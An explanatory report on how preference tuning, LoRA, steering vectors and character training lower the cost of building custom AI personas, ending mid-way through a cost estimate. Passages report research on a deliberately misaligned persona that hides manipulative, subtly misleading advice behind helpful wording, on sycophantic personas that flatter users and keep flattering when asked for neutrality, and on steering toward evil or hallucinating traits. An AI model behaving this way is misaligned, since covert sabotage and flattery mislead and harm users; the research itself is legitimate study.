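# Falling Costs of Preference Tuning and the Spread of Custom AI Personas

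## What is preference tuning, and why was it expensive?

Preference tuning is a stage of training that teaches a language model to answer the way someone prefers. The trainer takes pairs of answers to the same request, marks one answer in each pair as preferred and the other as rejected, and adjusts the model to make the preferred kind more likely. OpenAI, Meta and other large developers used the technique to turn raw text predictors into chat assistants. It can also give an assistant a particular character, whether warm, sarcastic, flattering or partisan. In 2022, preference tuning required paid workers to judge the answers and a cluster of graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most of the arithmetic in machine learning), so almost no one outside a few companies could do it.

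### From text predictor to persona

A language model consists of billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, that convert text into probabilities for the next token, a word or piece of a word. In pretraining, the developer sets the weights by running a huge body of text through the model and adjusting them slightly so that the token that came next in the text gets a higher probability. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes how Meta did this with 2 trillion tokens for models of 7 to 70 billion weights.

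A pretrained model encodes a lot of knowledge but makes a poor assistant. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) give an example in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They asked GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020, to write a short story in French about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece. GPT-3 produced three more story assignments, which is a reasonable prediction of what follows a writing exercise on a web page. InstructGPT, the version they had tuned, wrote the story.

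In this report, a base model is any existing model that someone sets out to adapt, even if its developer already tuned it for chat. The simplest way to adapt one is with a system prompt, which is text that the operator places before the conversation and that applies to every reply, such as "Act as Oscar Wilde". Early versions of Llama 2's chat model stopped following such instructions after a few turns, so Meta had to train the model specifically to follow them for twenty turns or more.

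The operator usually wants a persona, meaning the stable manner, traits and apparent values that a model shows in conversation. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) trained small models into eleven personas and asked them where to buy steroids. The original model said it could not help. A sarcastic version teased the user about becoming the next Arnold Schwarzenegger, and a caring one gently suggested healthier approaches. All three refused, so the training had changed the manner of the answer but not its substance. Such training can also change the substance, as with another of the eleven personas, a saboteur that hides malice in helpful-sounding advice.

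Who can tune a model depends on who holds its weights. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it and modify it. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and gives customers access to the model over the internet. Some developers let customers tune a closed model, but *Fine-Tuning Open Source Models*, from Stanford's computing guide RCpedia, notes that customers cannot download the result. Starting from open weights also avoids the largest expense, pretraining, which took 3.3 million GPU-hours for the Llama 2 family.

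### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The first form of preference tuning to reach large chat products was reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The two terms are often used interchangeably, but *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) treats RLHF as one member of a wider family of methods. RLHF began with simulated robots and Atari games, where it was cheap. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) put 5,000 human judgements at about five hours of work, or $36 at the US minimum wage. That is under four seconds per judgement, which is too little time for anyone to read two long answers.

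For a chat model, the process usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which people write good answers to several thousand prompts and the developer trains the model to imitate them. Annotators then compare the model's answers. At Meta, an annotator wrote a prompt, read two answers from different variants of the model, picked one, and marked how much better it was. OpenAI's labellers ranked four to nine answers at a time, which produces more comparison pairs per prompt.

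The developer next fits a reward model, a second network that scores answers as a judge would. It is typically a copy of the language model with the final layer replaced, so that it outputs one number instead of a next token. The link between scores and human choices is a formula known as the Bradley–Terry model. If $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the probability that a person prefers answer 1 to answer 2 is

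$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Only the gap matters, so adding ten points to both scores changes nothing. Training the reward model means finding the scores that make the recorded human choices as probable as possible.

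In the last step the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) shifts the weights towards answers that score well. The quantity it maximises has two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The first part is the average score. The second is a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the answer probabilities of the tuned model $\pi$ have moved from those of the original model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. A larger $\beta$ makes the penalty stronger. Without the penalty, the model learns to produce odd text that the reward model overrates and people dislike.

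PPO is computationally demanding because it uses four networks: the model in training, a frozen copy of the original, the reward model, and a network that estimates expected reward. It also has to generate new text throughout training. Touvron and colleagues found that generation ran about twenty times slower under their training set-up until they changed how the machines stored the weights.

These equations contain no term for truth or for the user's interests. The reward model learns to reproduce its judges' choices, and the judges follow instructions. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they had tuned GPT-3 to the preferences of a particular set of contractors, who followed rules that OpenAI's researchers wrote. They also noted that a business customer might want a model that maximises the time people spend on its platform, which those people may not want.

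### What the labels and the computing cost

Two projects serve as baselines. A petaflop/s-day, the unit in the table, is one day of computing at a million billion operations per second.

| | Ouyang and colleagues: InstructGPT | Touvron and colleagues: Llama 2-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Labellers | About 40 contractors | Outside vendors' annotators, screened by four tests |
| Written demonstrations | About 13,000 | 27,540 |
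| Comparisons | 33,207 prompts, each with 4 to 9 ranked answers | 1,418,091 pairs |
| Computing for pretraining | 3,640 petaflop/s-days | 3.3 million GPU-hours for four model sizes |
| Computing for tuning | 4.9 petaflop/s-days for imitation, 60 for PPO | 200 to 400 PPO steps, about 330 seconds each for the largest model |

A ranking of four answers contains six pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, so InstructGPT's rankings contain about 200,000 to 1.2 million pairs. Both projects worked at a similar scale. They needed that many pairs because the signal is noisy. OpenAI's labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and its reward models predicted their choices with roughly 72% accuracy. Meta's helpfulness model picked the preferred answer 81% of the time when annotators had rated it significantly better, but only 55%, close to chance, when they had barely seen a difference.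 Accuracy was still rising with more data when Meta stopped.

Computing was a small part of the cost of tuning. InstructGPT's two final runs used less than 2% of the computing used to pretrain GPT-3. A PPO run on the largest Llama 2 model works out at 18 to 37 hours. Even with a thousand GPUs busy throughout, that would be around 2% of the 1.7 million GPU-hours used to pretrain that model, though Meta also used computing for reward models and several earlier rounds of tuning.

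The cost of the labour is harder to establish because Meta didn't publish it. Nathan Lambert, who has built such training pipelines, writes the newsletter Interconnects. In his first post on the release, Interconnects' *Llama 2*, he guessed that the preference data cost about $25 million at market rates. Within days, in Interconnects' *Llama 2 follow-up*, he noticed that he had confused prompts with conversational turns and cut the estimate to about $8 million, within a total of $20 million to $45 million for the project. The $8 million comes to between five and six dollars per comparison. *The Economics of Alignment*, a post on a personal blog, estimates $0.30 to $0.67 per pair, which would put Meta's whole set under $1 million. That estimate leaves out coordination and quality control and uses rates for simple tasks, whereas Meta's examples averaged four turns and about 800 tokens. Lambert's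 revised figure looks closer to the truth, but both are estimates, and the tenfold gap between them shows how little anyone outside these companies knew about the cost.

By Lambert's numbers, labels took between a fifth and two-fifths of a budget that also covered pretraining. Developers who start from open weights don't pay for pretraining, so labels become their dominant cost. The spending did improve the models' answers. OpenAI's labellers preferred the answers of a tuned model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the untuned GPT-3, which has 175 billion. Meta's team also found an early hint of where savings would come from. When they checked 180 examples by hand, the model's own answers after supervised fine-tuning were often as good as the ones they were paying people to write.

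### DPO removes the reward model

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, came out of Stanford in 2023. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the same objective as RLHF, score minus drift penalty, and used a known fact about it. For any reward, the best possible tuned model has an exact formula:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

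The formula scales the original model's probability for each answer up or down according to that answer's score. $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Computing it means summing over every possible answer, which is infeasible in practice, so the formula had been of little use.

The trick is to read the formula backwards. Solved for the reward, it gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

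Bradley–Terry uses only the gap between two scores, and $Z(x)$ is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels. What remains is a loss, a quantity for training to make small, that contains no reward model at all:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(s(y_w) - s(y_l)\big)\big], \qquad s(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $y_w$ is the preferred answer, $y_l$ the rejected one, and $\pi_\theta$ the model in training. $s(y_w)$ measures how much more likely the preferred answer has become than it was under the original model, and $s(y_l)$ does the same for the rejected answer. Their difference serves as the score gap, and $\beta$ scales it. $\sigma$ turns the scaled gap into the probability of ranking the pair as the judge did, the negative logarithm makes the loss large when that probability is low, and $\mathbb{E}$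 averages over all the pairs.

Before training, the two models are identical, so both terms are zero and the probability is 50%. Suppose training makes the preferred answer ten times more likely and the rejected one ten times less likely. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the value Maiya and colleagues used for their personas, the probability rises only to 61%, so training continues to change the model. With $\beta$ at 1, the probability would already be 99% and training would nearly stop. A small $\beta$ therefore lets the model move far from the original, just as a small drift penalty does in RLHF.

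Each training step makes the preferred answer more probable and the rejected one less probable, with the largest adjustments for pairs the model still ranks wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that leaving out this weighting could make the model degenerate. The weighted version matched or beat PPO at controlling sentiment, summarising and single-turn dialogue. They tested it on models of up to 6 billion weights, which was small even then but close to the size of the models people now tune into personas.

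DPO requires less computing and, perhaps more importantly, less skill than PPO. It removes two of PPO's four networks and the text generation inside the training loop. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also lists simpler implementation and steadier training among DPO's advantages. Developers still have to obtain the preference pairs.

### LoRA shrinks what has to be trained

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, predates DPO by two years and attacks a different cost. Ordinary fine-tuning updates every weight and leaves the trainer with a second model as large as the first. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, froze the original weights and trained a small addition to them. For a weight matrix $W_0$, the adapted layer uses

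$$W = W_0 + BA$$

where $B$ is tall and narrow and $A$ is short and wide. Their shared inner dimension is the rank, and it limits how complicated a change the adapter can express. $B$ starts out as all zeros, so the adapted model begins exactly where the original stands.

A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a typical size in a mid-sized model, holds 16,777,216 weights. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the size of an adapter as the rank multiplied by the sum of the matrix's inputs and outputs. At rank 64, the adapter has 64 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 524,288 weights, or about 3% as many as the original matrix. At rank 8, it has 65,536, or about 0.4%.

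Memory falls by less than those percentages suggest, because the machine must still load the frozen weights. The saving comes from training fewer weights, since a standard optimiser stores a gradient and two running averages for each one it trains. For GPT-3, Hu and colleagues cut training memory from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. With rank 4 adapters on only some of the matrices, the saved file shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A hundred adapted versions of GPT-3 would therefore take up 354 gigabytes instead of 35 terabytes, and an operator can switch between them on a running machine.

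That last property lets one copy of a large model support many personas, each stored in a file small enough to send to a friend. LoRA and DPO also work well together, because the frozen model with the adapter switched off can serve as the reference model that the DPO loss requires. Maiya and colleagues combined the two, using adapters of rank 64, to train their eleven personas.

### Five separate bills

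DPO and LoRA reduced the computing cost of a custom persona, but not the cost of human preference labels. According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a smaller contract for human comparisons still costs around $500,000. Many new teams therefore skip human labels. They can train on synthetic preference data, which is written by models, or skip training and use steering vectors, which adjust a model's internal activations as it runs.

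The need for expertise adds to the expense. A vendor delivers comparisons in weekly batches over perhaps six weeks, and the buyer must feed each batch into a working pipeline before the next one arrives. Lambert describes first-time teams that were not ready for this and had to keep buying data about models they no longer trusted.

Evaluation is an easily overlooked expense. The reward score is a poor test of the model because training directly optimizes it. Users soon found that Llama 2's chat model refused to explain how to make spicy mayonnaise, which Interconnects linked to too many training steps against an imperfect reward model. Meta had human raters judge responses to more than 4,000 prompts, with three raters per prompt, but the raters agreed only moderately.

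The last step is distribution, which means hosting the model and finding it an audience. LoRA lets many personas share one hosted model, but that model is still large and needs substantial hardware even before it has any users. When Llama 2 was released, Hugging Face, which runs the main library of open models, recommended eight high-end GPUs to serve the 70-billion-weight version.

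## How can a persona be changed without human labels or one's own GPUs?

An operator who can describe a persona in writing no longer needs people to judge answers. The operator can put the description in a prompt, or use it to compute a steering vector or generate synthetic preference data for tuning. The model's host supplies the GPUs for prompting, and a fine-tuning service can supply them for tuning. Steering involves no training, but the operator needs access to the model's internals while it runs, which ordinary paid access to a closed model doesn't include.

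### Prompting

Prompting takes the least work. *Persona Non Grata* (2026), which compares ways of giving models a personality, used a system prompt of about 50 words, and a second version added five sample dialogues that displayed the trait. Maiya and colleagues wrote a longer template that names the assistant, describes it as a new AI system, lists its traits, and tells it never to disclose or comment on them. They found that models took on the role more readily when the prompt named the assistant and called it new.

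Recent open-weight models follow written persona descriptions well. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) wrote constitutions for a persona that is cautious with money and other resources, and tested them on four models of 9 to 31 billion parameters. With the constitution in the prompt, all four adopted the persona easily, and did it so well that the team used the prompted models as the upper reference point for its trained ones.

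However, the rest of the conversation can weaken a prompt's influence. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) followed prompted personas through long dialogues and found that they faded steadily. The models got worse at following instructions specific to their character, and their answers to a personality questionnaire became more like those the same models gave without a persona.

The speed of this drift is less certain. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites a finding that models drift significantly within eight rounds, perhaps because the system prompt becomes a smaller share of the text the model attends to. But as *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) notes, that result came from an older model, the 70-billion-weight Llama 2, talking to itself, so it is weak evidence about current models.

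How far a model drifts from its persona depends on the subject of the conversation as well as its length. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) ran 100 simulated conversations of up to 15 turns in each of several areas, using models with no system prompt, and tracked their activations. The models stayed close to their default assistant persona while helping with code or writing. They moved far from it when the simulated user asked philosophical questions about AI or worked through emotional problems, which is the kind of conversation companion apps are made for. The developers had trained that default persona into the weights, so training doesn't fully prevent drift either.

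A prompt can also be lost when agent software saves a session and resumes it later, as it often does. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) cites bug reports from several such programs that failed to restore the system prompt. The earlier conversation still showed the persona, but the instruction that set it was gone, and whether the persona survived depended on what the user said next.

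A prompt can't undo a model's training. Anthropic publishes the system prompts for its Claude models, and *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) tested whether they suppress unwanted habits that Claude picked up in training. The prompts made the habits much rarer but didn't eliminate them. Some training also makes models respond less to persona prompts. *PerMix-RLVR* (2026) found this in models trained with reinforcement learning on checkable rewards, such as whether a maths answer is correct. Their performance varies less with the assigned persona, but they also play the persona less vividly. Developers now use this kind of training widely to improve reasoning, so models that reason well may be worse at playing personas.

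### Computing a steering vector

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a few thousand numbers, called activations, for every token. The activations carry what the model has computed so far. Some traits correspond roughly to a direction in activation space, so adding a fixed list of numbers (a steering vector) to the activations pushes the model's output towards the trait.

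In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues published an automated way to find such directions for personality traits. Heyman and Vandeputte reused the procedure and describe it in detail in *Steer Like the LLM* (2026). For each trait, the procedure generates five instructions that call for the trait, five that call for its opposite, and 20 ordinary questions, plus another 20 for testing. *Steering at the Source* (2026) prints examples for an evil persona, in which an instruction to prioritise cruelty is paired with one to show kindness. The model to be steered answers each of the first 20 questions ten times under every instruction, which gives 1,000 answers meant to show the trait and 1,000 meant to show its opposite. A second model then discards answers that are incoherent or don't match their instruction.

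The vector is the difference between the average activations of the two sets. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, give the formula for layer $l$, which in slightly simplified notation is

$$v^{(l)} = \bar{h}^{(l)}_{\text{with trait}} - \bar{h}^{(l)}_{\text{without trait}}$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the mean activation over all the tokens of all the answers in a set. Both sets answer the same questions, so whatever relates to the topic largely cancels, and what remains is mostly the trait. When the model later talks to a user, the operator's software adds the vector to the activations $h_t$ of each token $t$:

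$$\tilde{h}^{(l)}_t = h^{(l)}_t + \alpha\, v^{(l)}$$

The number $\alpha$ scales the vector. Suppose an activation averages 0.9 in flattering answers and 0.4 in frank ones. The vector's entry for it is the difference, 0.5, so with $\alpha$ at 2 the software adds 1.0 to that activation at every token. With a negative $\alpha$ it subtracts, so the same vector can make a model more flattering or more frank.

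Steering a model with a vector requires no human labels and doesn't change the model's weights. The vector holds a few thousand numbers per layer, far fewer than a LoRA adapter. But the operator still needs a machine that can run the whole model, and a way to read and alter its activations. Subbiah and colleagues therefore had to use open-weight models, which they ran on two A100 data-centre GPUs. They used a closed model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to write the questions and instructions, but the answers had to come from the model they wanted to steer.

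The operator also has to find a good value for $\alpha$. If it is too low, the trait doesn't show, and if it is too high, the text becomes incoherent. Subbiah and colleagues searched over two layers and a range of strengths for each trait, and kept the setting that expressed the trait most strongly while a judge model scored coherence at 75 out of 100 or higher. The right value also varies between models. Maiya and colleagues needed strengths of 0.7, 4.0 and 525 to get similar results from three models, and found each by hand.

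### The limits of steering

Most early work on steering tested a handful of traits, one at a time. Subbiah and colleagues extracted vectors for 36 writing preferences on two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Steering worked best for traits that affect a whole answer and that models already display often, such as a formal tone, bullet points or a step-by-step structure. It worked badly for screenplay format, third-person narration and rhyme, which matters only at the end of a line, whereas the vector pushes equally on every word.

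Vectors also transferred unreliably to new tasks. The team extracted them from answers to short general questions, then applied them while the models summarised documents and wrote emails. Many traits weakened, more of them in summaries than in emails, but a few, such as the style of a tweet, became stronger. An operator therefore has to test a vector on the task it will be used for.

A persona usually has several traits, and combining them is harder still. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) argues that steering should have an advantage here, because a developer can add two vectors together but can't simply merge separate models tuned for extraversion and conscientiousness. In Subbiah and colleagues' tests, however, steering two traits at once cut the expression of each by an average of 16 to 40 points out of 100, depending on the model and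 the method of combination. The methods that kept the traits strongest often produced incoherent text. With four vectors, most methods produced text that showed none of the requested traits.

Wicaksana, Qorib and colleagues (2026) offer a partial remedy in *SYNC*. For each token, their software measures which layer is most receptive to each trait and adds that trait's vector there. It beat two simpler methods in 21 of 28 comparisons across two models, but in all four comparisons involving sycophancy, a simpler method produced more of it.

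Maiya and colleagues avoided having to combine separate traits by computing a single vector from a full description of each persona. With this method, traits can't be adjusted independently, and the text was still unreliable. When a user suggested that vaccines are mostly a way for doctors to make money, their Llama model, steered to be sarcastic, replied in capital letters and then ran dozens of words together with hyphens.

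Heyman and Vandeputte found a likely reason for such failures by measuring how a prompt changes a model's activations. The prompt had a strong effect at some tokens and almost none at others, whereas an ordinary steering vector adds the same amount at every token. They compared prompting with ordinary steering on evil, sycophantic and hallucinating personas, adjusting the steering strength until the steered text was as coherent as the prompted text. Across three models, ordinary steering scored between 29 and 35 on a 100-point scale of trait strength, while prompting scored between 72 and 96.

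Steering overtook prompting on all three models, scoring between 84 and 96, after a small component was trained to set the steering strength separately for each token and layer so that the steered activations resembled the prompted ones. But this version needs a training run for every trait, which removes much of the convenience that made steering attractive.

A vector's effect can also depend on the persona already in place. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, found a direction in Google's Gemma 3 27B that tracks which of two tasks the model prefers. Adding it at one task and subtracting it at the other moved the chance that the model chose the first task from about 1% to about 99%. They derived the direction from the default assistant, but it also controlled the choices of other prompted personas. When they applied it in open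 conversation, it appeared to make an evil persona more evil but had no such effect on the default assistant. An operator who tests a vector only on the default assistant may therefore miss its effect on a prompted persona.

### Tuning on data that models write

An operator can prompt a model to behave as they want, record its behaviour, and train on the recordings. Maiya and colleagues built the first open version of this process, which they call character training. Large developers already used similar methods but hadn't published the details.

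The process starts with a constitution, here a handwritten list of about ten first-person statements. The one for a humorous persona includes "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter". For each statement, the team also wrote several user requests that could bring out the trait, and had Llama 3.3 70B generate many more like them. They added these to an existing set of general prompts.

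The team then built the preference pairs. A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, acted as the teacher, answering each request in character with the constitution in its system prompt. Because it reasons in writing before it answers, the team started its reasoning with a sentence about staying true to the traits. The student, the model being tuned, answered the same requests without these instructions. In each pair, the teacher's answer was labeled as preferred and the student's as rejected, so no person or model had to compare them.

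The team then tuned the student on about six million tokens of these pairs, using DPO and a LoRA adapter. They left the teacher's system prompt out of the training data, so the student learned to show the persona without it. The student may also pick up some of the teacher's general habits along with the persona, because the two answers in each pair come from different models and DPO favours everything that sets the preferred answers apart.

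In the last stage, the partly trained student wrote more training data about itself. It wrote 10,000 self-reflections, 1,000 for each of ten prompts, which asked for texts such as a diary entry or a Wikipedia-style biography. A Llama model with a nonchalant persona wrote that its name stood for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI". The student also held 2,000 conversations with a copy of itself, each ten turns long. These varied more than the reflections, and including them made the final model less repetitive. Shorter conversations were unimaginative, and longer ones became too obscure to follow. The team trained the student to imitate all 12,000 texts, about eight million tokens, and merged the results of both stages into one adapter.

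They did this for 11 personas on three models already tuned for chat: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B. The personas were sarcastic, humorous, remorseful, nonchalant, impulsive, sycophantic, mathematical, poetic, loving, misaligned, and one called flourishing, which tells hard truths and puts the good of humanity first.

The sycophantic persona shows how much the method can change an answer. A user asked for help with an essay arguing that all music since the 20th century is objectively bad. The original Llama offered help but listed counterarguments, including that taste in music is subjective. The sycophantic version called the user's view "truly remarkable", raised no objections, and suggested a section on the decline of melodic complexity.

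The misaligned persona is the saboteur mentioned earlier. When asked how to gain control in a relationship, it suggested making the partner feel guilty with passive-aggressive remarks. Evil models from earlier experiments talked like cartoon villains, and one advised an unhappy wife to hire a hitman. Given the same complaint, the misaligned Llama sympathised and asked leading questions about whether the marriage was worth continuing. Maiya and colleagues consider this behaviour more realistic, and it would also be harder for a user to notice.

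### What the training changed

Maiya and colleagues measured a model's character without asking it to describe itself. They gave the model two traits, such as pedantic and supportive, and told it to adopt one without saying which. A judge model then read the answer and decided which trait the model had picked. After 25,000 rounds over a list of about 150 traits, they ranked the traits using Elo, the system used to rate chess players.

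Before training, the three models had clearly different characters. Qwen tended to be methodical and formal, while Gemma was excitable. The average correlation between their trait rankings was 0.44, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. Training with the loving constitution, a one-page description of the persona, gave them much the same character and raised the correlation to 0.87. Traits that conflict with a persona also fell in the rankings, although the constitutions describe only the behaviour to encourage.

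Two features of the set-up may make the result look better than it is. All three students learned from the same teacher, GLM 4.5 Air, so they may have converged partly on its habits. GLM 4.5 Air was also the judge. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge that using models as judges risks bias and circularity, and recommend checking the findings with human raters.

They also report that the training has little or no effect on general ability. Their figures mostly support this, with one exception. They ran five standard benchmarks on three of the personas, and the table shows two of those benchmarks: MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

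| Score (%) | Original | Flourishing | Loving | Misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 67.4 | 64.1 | 65.3 | 53.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, MMLU | 74.1 | 74.2 | 74.4 | 73.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B, MMLU | 60.6 | 59.5 | 59.2 | 56.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TruthfulQA | 45.9 | 42.9 | 45.4 | 34.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, TruthfulQA | 54.7 | 47.9 | 47.4 | 35.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B, TruthfulQA | 43.9 | 44.5 | 46.6 | 35.8 |

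The misaligned persona's losses may be deliberate, since its constitution calls for subtly misleading answers. But Qwen also lost about seven points on TruthfulQA with each of the two benign personas, well beyond the roughly one-point margin of error. The team didn't run these benchmarks on the sycophantic persona, so its effect on accuracy is unknown.

### Using a model as its own teacher

Character training needs a second model to write the preferred answers. Dhoot and colleagues did without one. Their student writes an answer with no persona prompt. A frozen copy of the same model, with the constitution in its system prompt, then calculates how likely it would have been to write each token of that answer. Training adjusts the student to reduce the gap:

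$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid c, x)\big]$$

Here $x$ is the request, $c$ the constitution, $y$ the student's answer, $\pi_\theta$ the student and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the frozen copy. The average is zero when the student behaves exactly the same without the constitution as the copy does with it, so the method trains the constitution's effect into the student's weights.

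The method worked much better on Google's Gemma 4 models than on two Qwen models. The Gemma models, with 12 and 31 billion parameters, came close to matching their prompted teachers on the main tests, while the Qwen models improved early in training and then stalled well short of theirs. The Gemma models barely changed until they had trained on about two million tokens, then improved sharply, so someone who stopped early would have concluded that the method had failed.

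The team also tried 12 versions of the constitution. Statements of identity, such as "I am risk-averse", worked better on all four models than rules for particular situations. Adding worked examples usually made results worse. Writing an effective constitution may therefore take less effort than expected.

As a side effect, the training made all four models more likely to prefer immediate rewards over larger later ones. Their general knowledge hardly changed. Someone who tested only for the intended trait and general ability would have missed the shift.

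A similar method can need much more hardware. *OSPD* (2026) trains a model to play fictional characters as well from a summary of about 100 tokens as from a full profile of about 2,000. It used eight H100s, high-end data-centre GPUs, for a model with only 7 billion weights.

### How the routes compare

Maiya and colleagues compared prompting, steering and character training on the same models and personas. To measure robustness, they added an instruction to break character, such as a request to ignore role-play and answer naturally, and trained a classifier to detect which persona was still visible. Prompted personas broke easily and reverted to a generic helpful assistant. Steering held up much better on Llama and Gemma but poorly on Qwen. Character training was the most robust on average.

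They also tested whether a persona could recover from an out-of-character start. The original model answered a question, and the tuned model then had to respond to "Tell me more". The table gives the classifier's score for staying in character, where 1 is perfect, and how often a judge model found character-trained answers more coherent than those from the other routes.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
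|---|---|---|---|
| In character after DPO only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| In character after DPO and self-written data | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| More coherent than prompting | 89.2% | 93.4% | 56.5% |
| More coherent than steering | 78.4% | 94.4% | 82.1% |

The self-written data clearly helped. Tuning also beat steering on coherence in every case, but its advantage over prompting nearly disappeared on Gemma, where its 56.5% was about one standard error from an even split. The team noticed that Gemma exaggerated its prompted personas less than the other two models did, so prompting may have looked weak partly because the small models tested exaggerate prompted personas.

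Prompting did better in other tests. In *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared prompting with steering on 72 targets across personality, sentiment and language. The targets ranged from broad, such as expressing autonomy, to very specific, such as including the word "self-authored". A judge model scored answers from 0 to 4 on a measure that combines the target behaviour with fluency and following instructions. On Gemma 2 9B, prompting with three examples averaged 3.12, the best steering method 2.56 and plain mean-difference vectors 1.98.

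Prompting and plain steering vectors performed similarly on broad personality traits, and both scored 3.10 on Gemma. On the most specific personality targets, prompting scored 3.47 and plain vectors scored 0.05. A steering vector can make a model more deferential in general, but it can't make the model use a catchphrase.

A small tuning job can easily turn out worse than a good prompt. Heyman and Vandeputte list scores out of 2 for many methods on AxBench, a benchmark of 500 narrow concepts for each of two Gemma 2 models. With the 9-billion-weight model, prompting scored 1.08, an ordinary LoRA adapter 0.60, and plain steering 0.32. Those adapters had only 72 training examples per concept, whereas Maiya and colleagues trained each persona on millions of tokens.

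The effort involved differs more clearly than the results do.

| | Prompting | Steering | Tuning on synthetic data |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the operator writes | About 50 words, perhaps with sample dialogues | A short definition of the trait | About ten statements and some sample requests for each |
| What models generate beforehand | Nothing | About 2,000 answers per trait | About 14 million tokens per persona |
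| Access required | The system prompt | The activations of a running model | The weights, or a fine-tuning service |
| Main adjustment | Rewording | Layer and strength, for each model and trait | Wording of the constitution, then retraining |

Operators can also combine prompting with steering. When Heyman and Vandeputte added steering to a prompt that asked for a particular format, models followed the instruction more often than with the prompt alone. With the best single-layer method, Mistral 7B's success rate rose from 62% to 86%, though its coherence score fell from 82 to 76.

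### When a prompt is enough

A prompt is usually enough for someone who runs the service, sends the system prompt with every request and keeps conversations fairly short. They can test a persona in an afternoon without a GPU of their own or the model's weights. Steering makes most sense for someone who already runs an open-weight model and wants to turn one broad trait up or down. For a complete persona, the 2026 results give little reason to choose plain steering vectors over a prompt.

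Tuning is worthwhile when the persona has to persist without its prompt. Anyone who publishes a model for others to download is in this position, because they can't control what prompts those people will use. Tuning is also worthwhile when users are likely to challenge the character, or when the model's existing training conflicts with it. Prompts are also weak in long emotional conversations, but the evidence for tuning is weaker there. Maiya and colleagues tested robustness over only one or two turns, and no one has shown that their personas would last through months of companionship.

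Robustness also has a drawback for the user. Some of the instructions in Maiya and colleagues' test were just to use a neutral tone, and a model scored well by keeping its persona anyway. A model that is only prompted to flatter will often give a neutral answer when the user asks for one, but a model trained to flatter is more likely to keep flattering.

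## What does a custom persona cost today, and which costs have not fallen?

Training one persona into an 8-billion-parameter model costs about $44 at November 2026 prices, including the synthetic data. That figure covers a single successful run of the character-training method described in the previous section. The developer's time, human testing, hosting and finding users can each cost far more, and cheaper training does little to reduce those costs.

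### The computing bill

The prices below come from Tinker, a fine-tuning service that the US start-up Thinking Machines Lab launched in October 2025. Before then, according to the company's *One Year of Tinker* (2026), tuning required an infrastructure team and a supply of GPUs, as well as setting up software and debugging failed runs. Customers write a training program on their own computers, and the program sends commands to Tinker's GPUs to generate text, compute gradients, update weights or save the result.

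Tinker charges by the token. Thinking Machines Lab's *Models & Pricing* lists Qwen3-8B at $0.195 per million tokens for input, $0.60 for output and $0.44 for training. GPT-OSS-20B has more than twice as many weights as Qwen3-8B but costs slightly less to train, because it uses only 3.6 billion of them for each token.

The sizes of the two training sets come from Maiya and colleagues: 6 million tokens of preference pairs and 8 million for the 12,000 self-written texts. The other quantities in this estimate are assumptions:

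- There are 6,000 preference pairs, with 500 tokens in each answer and 50 in each request.
- The teacher is GLM-5.3-Flash, a newer relative of the GLM 4.5 Air they used. It costs $0.84 per million tokens to read and $2.11 to write, and it writes two tokens of reasoning for every token of its answer.
- The system prompt, including the constitution, has 500 tokens.
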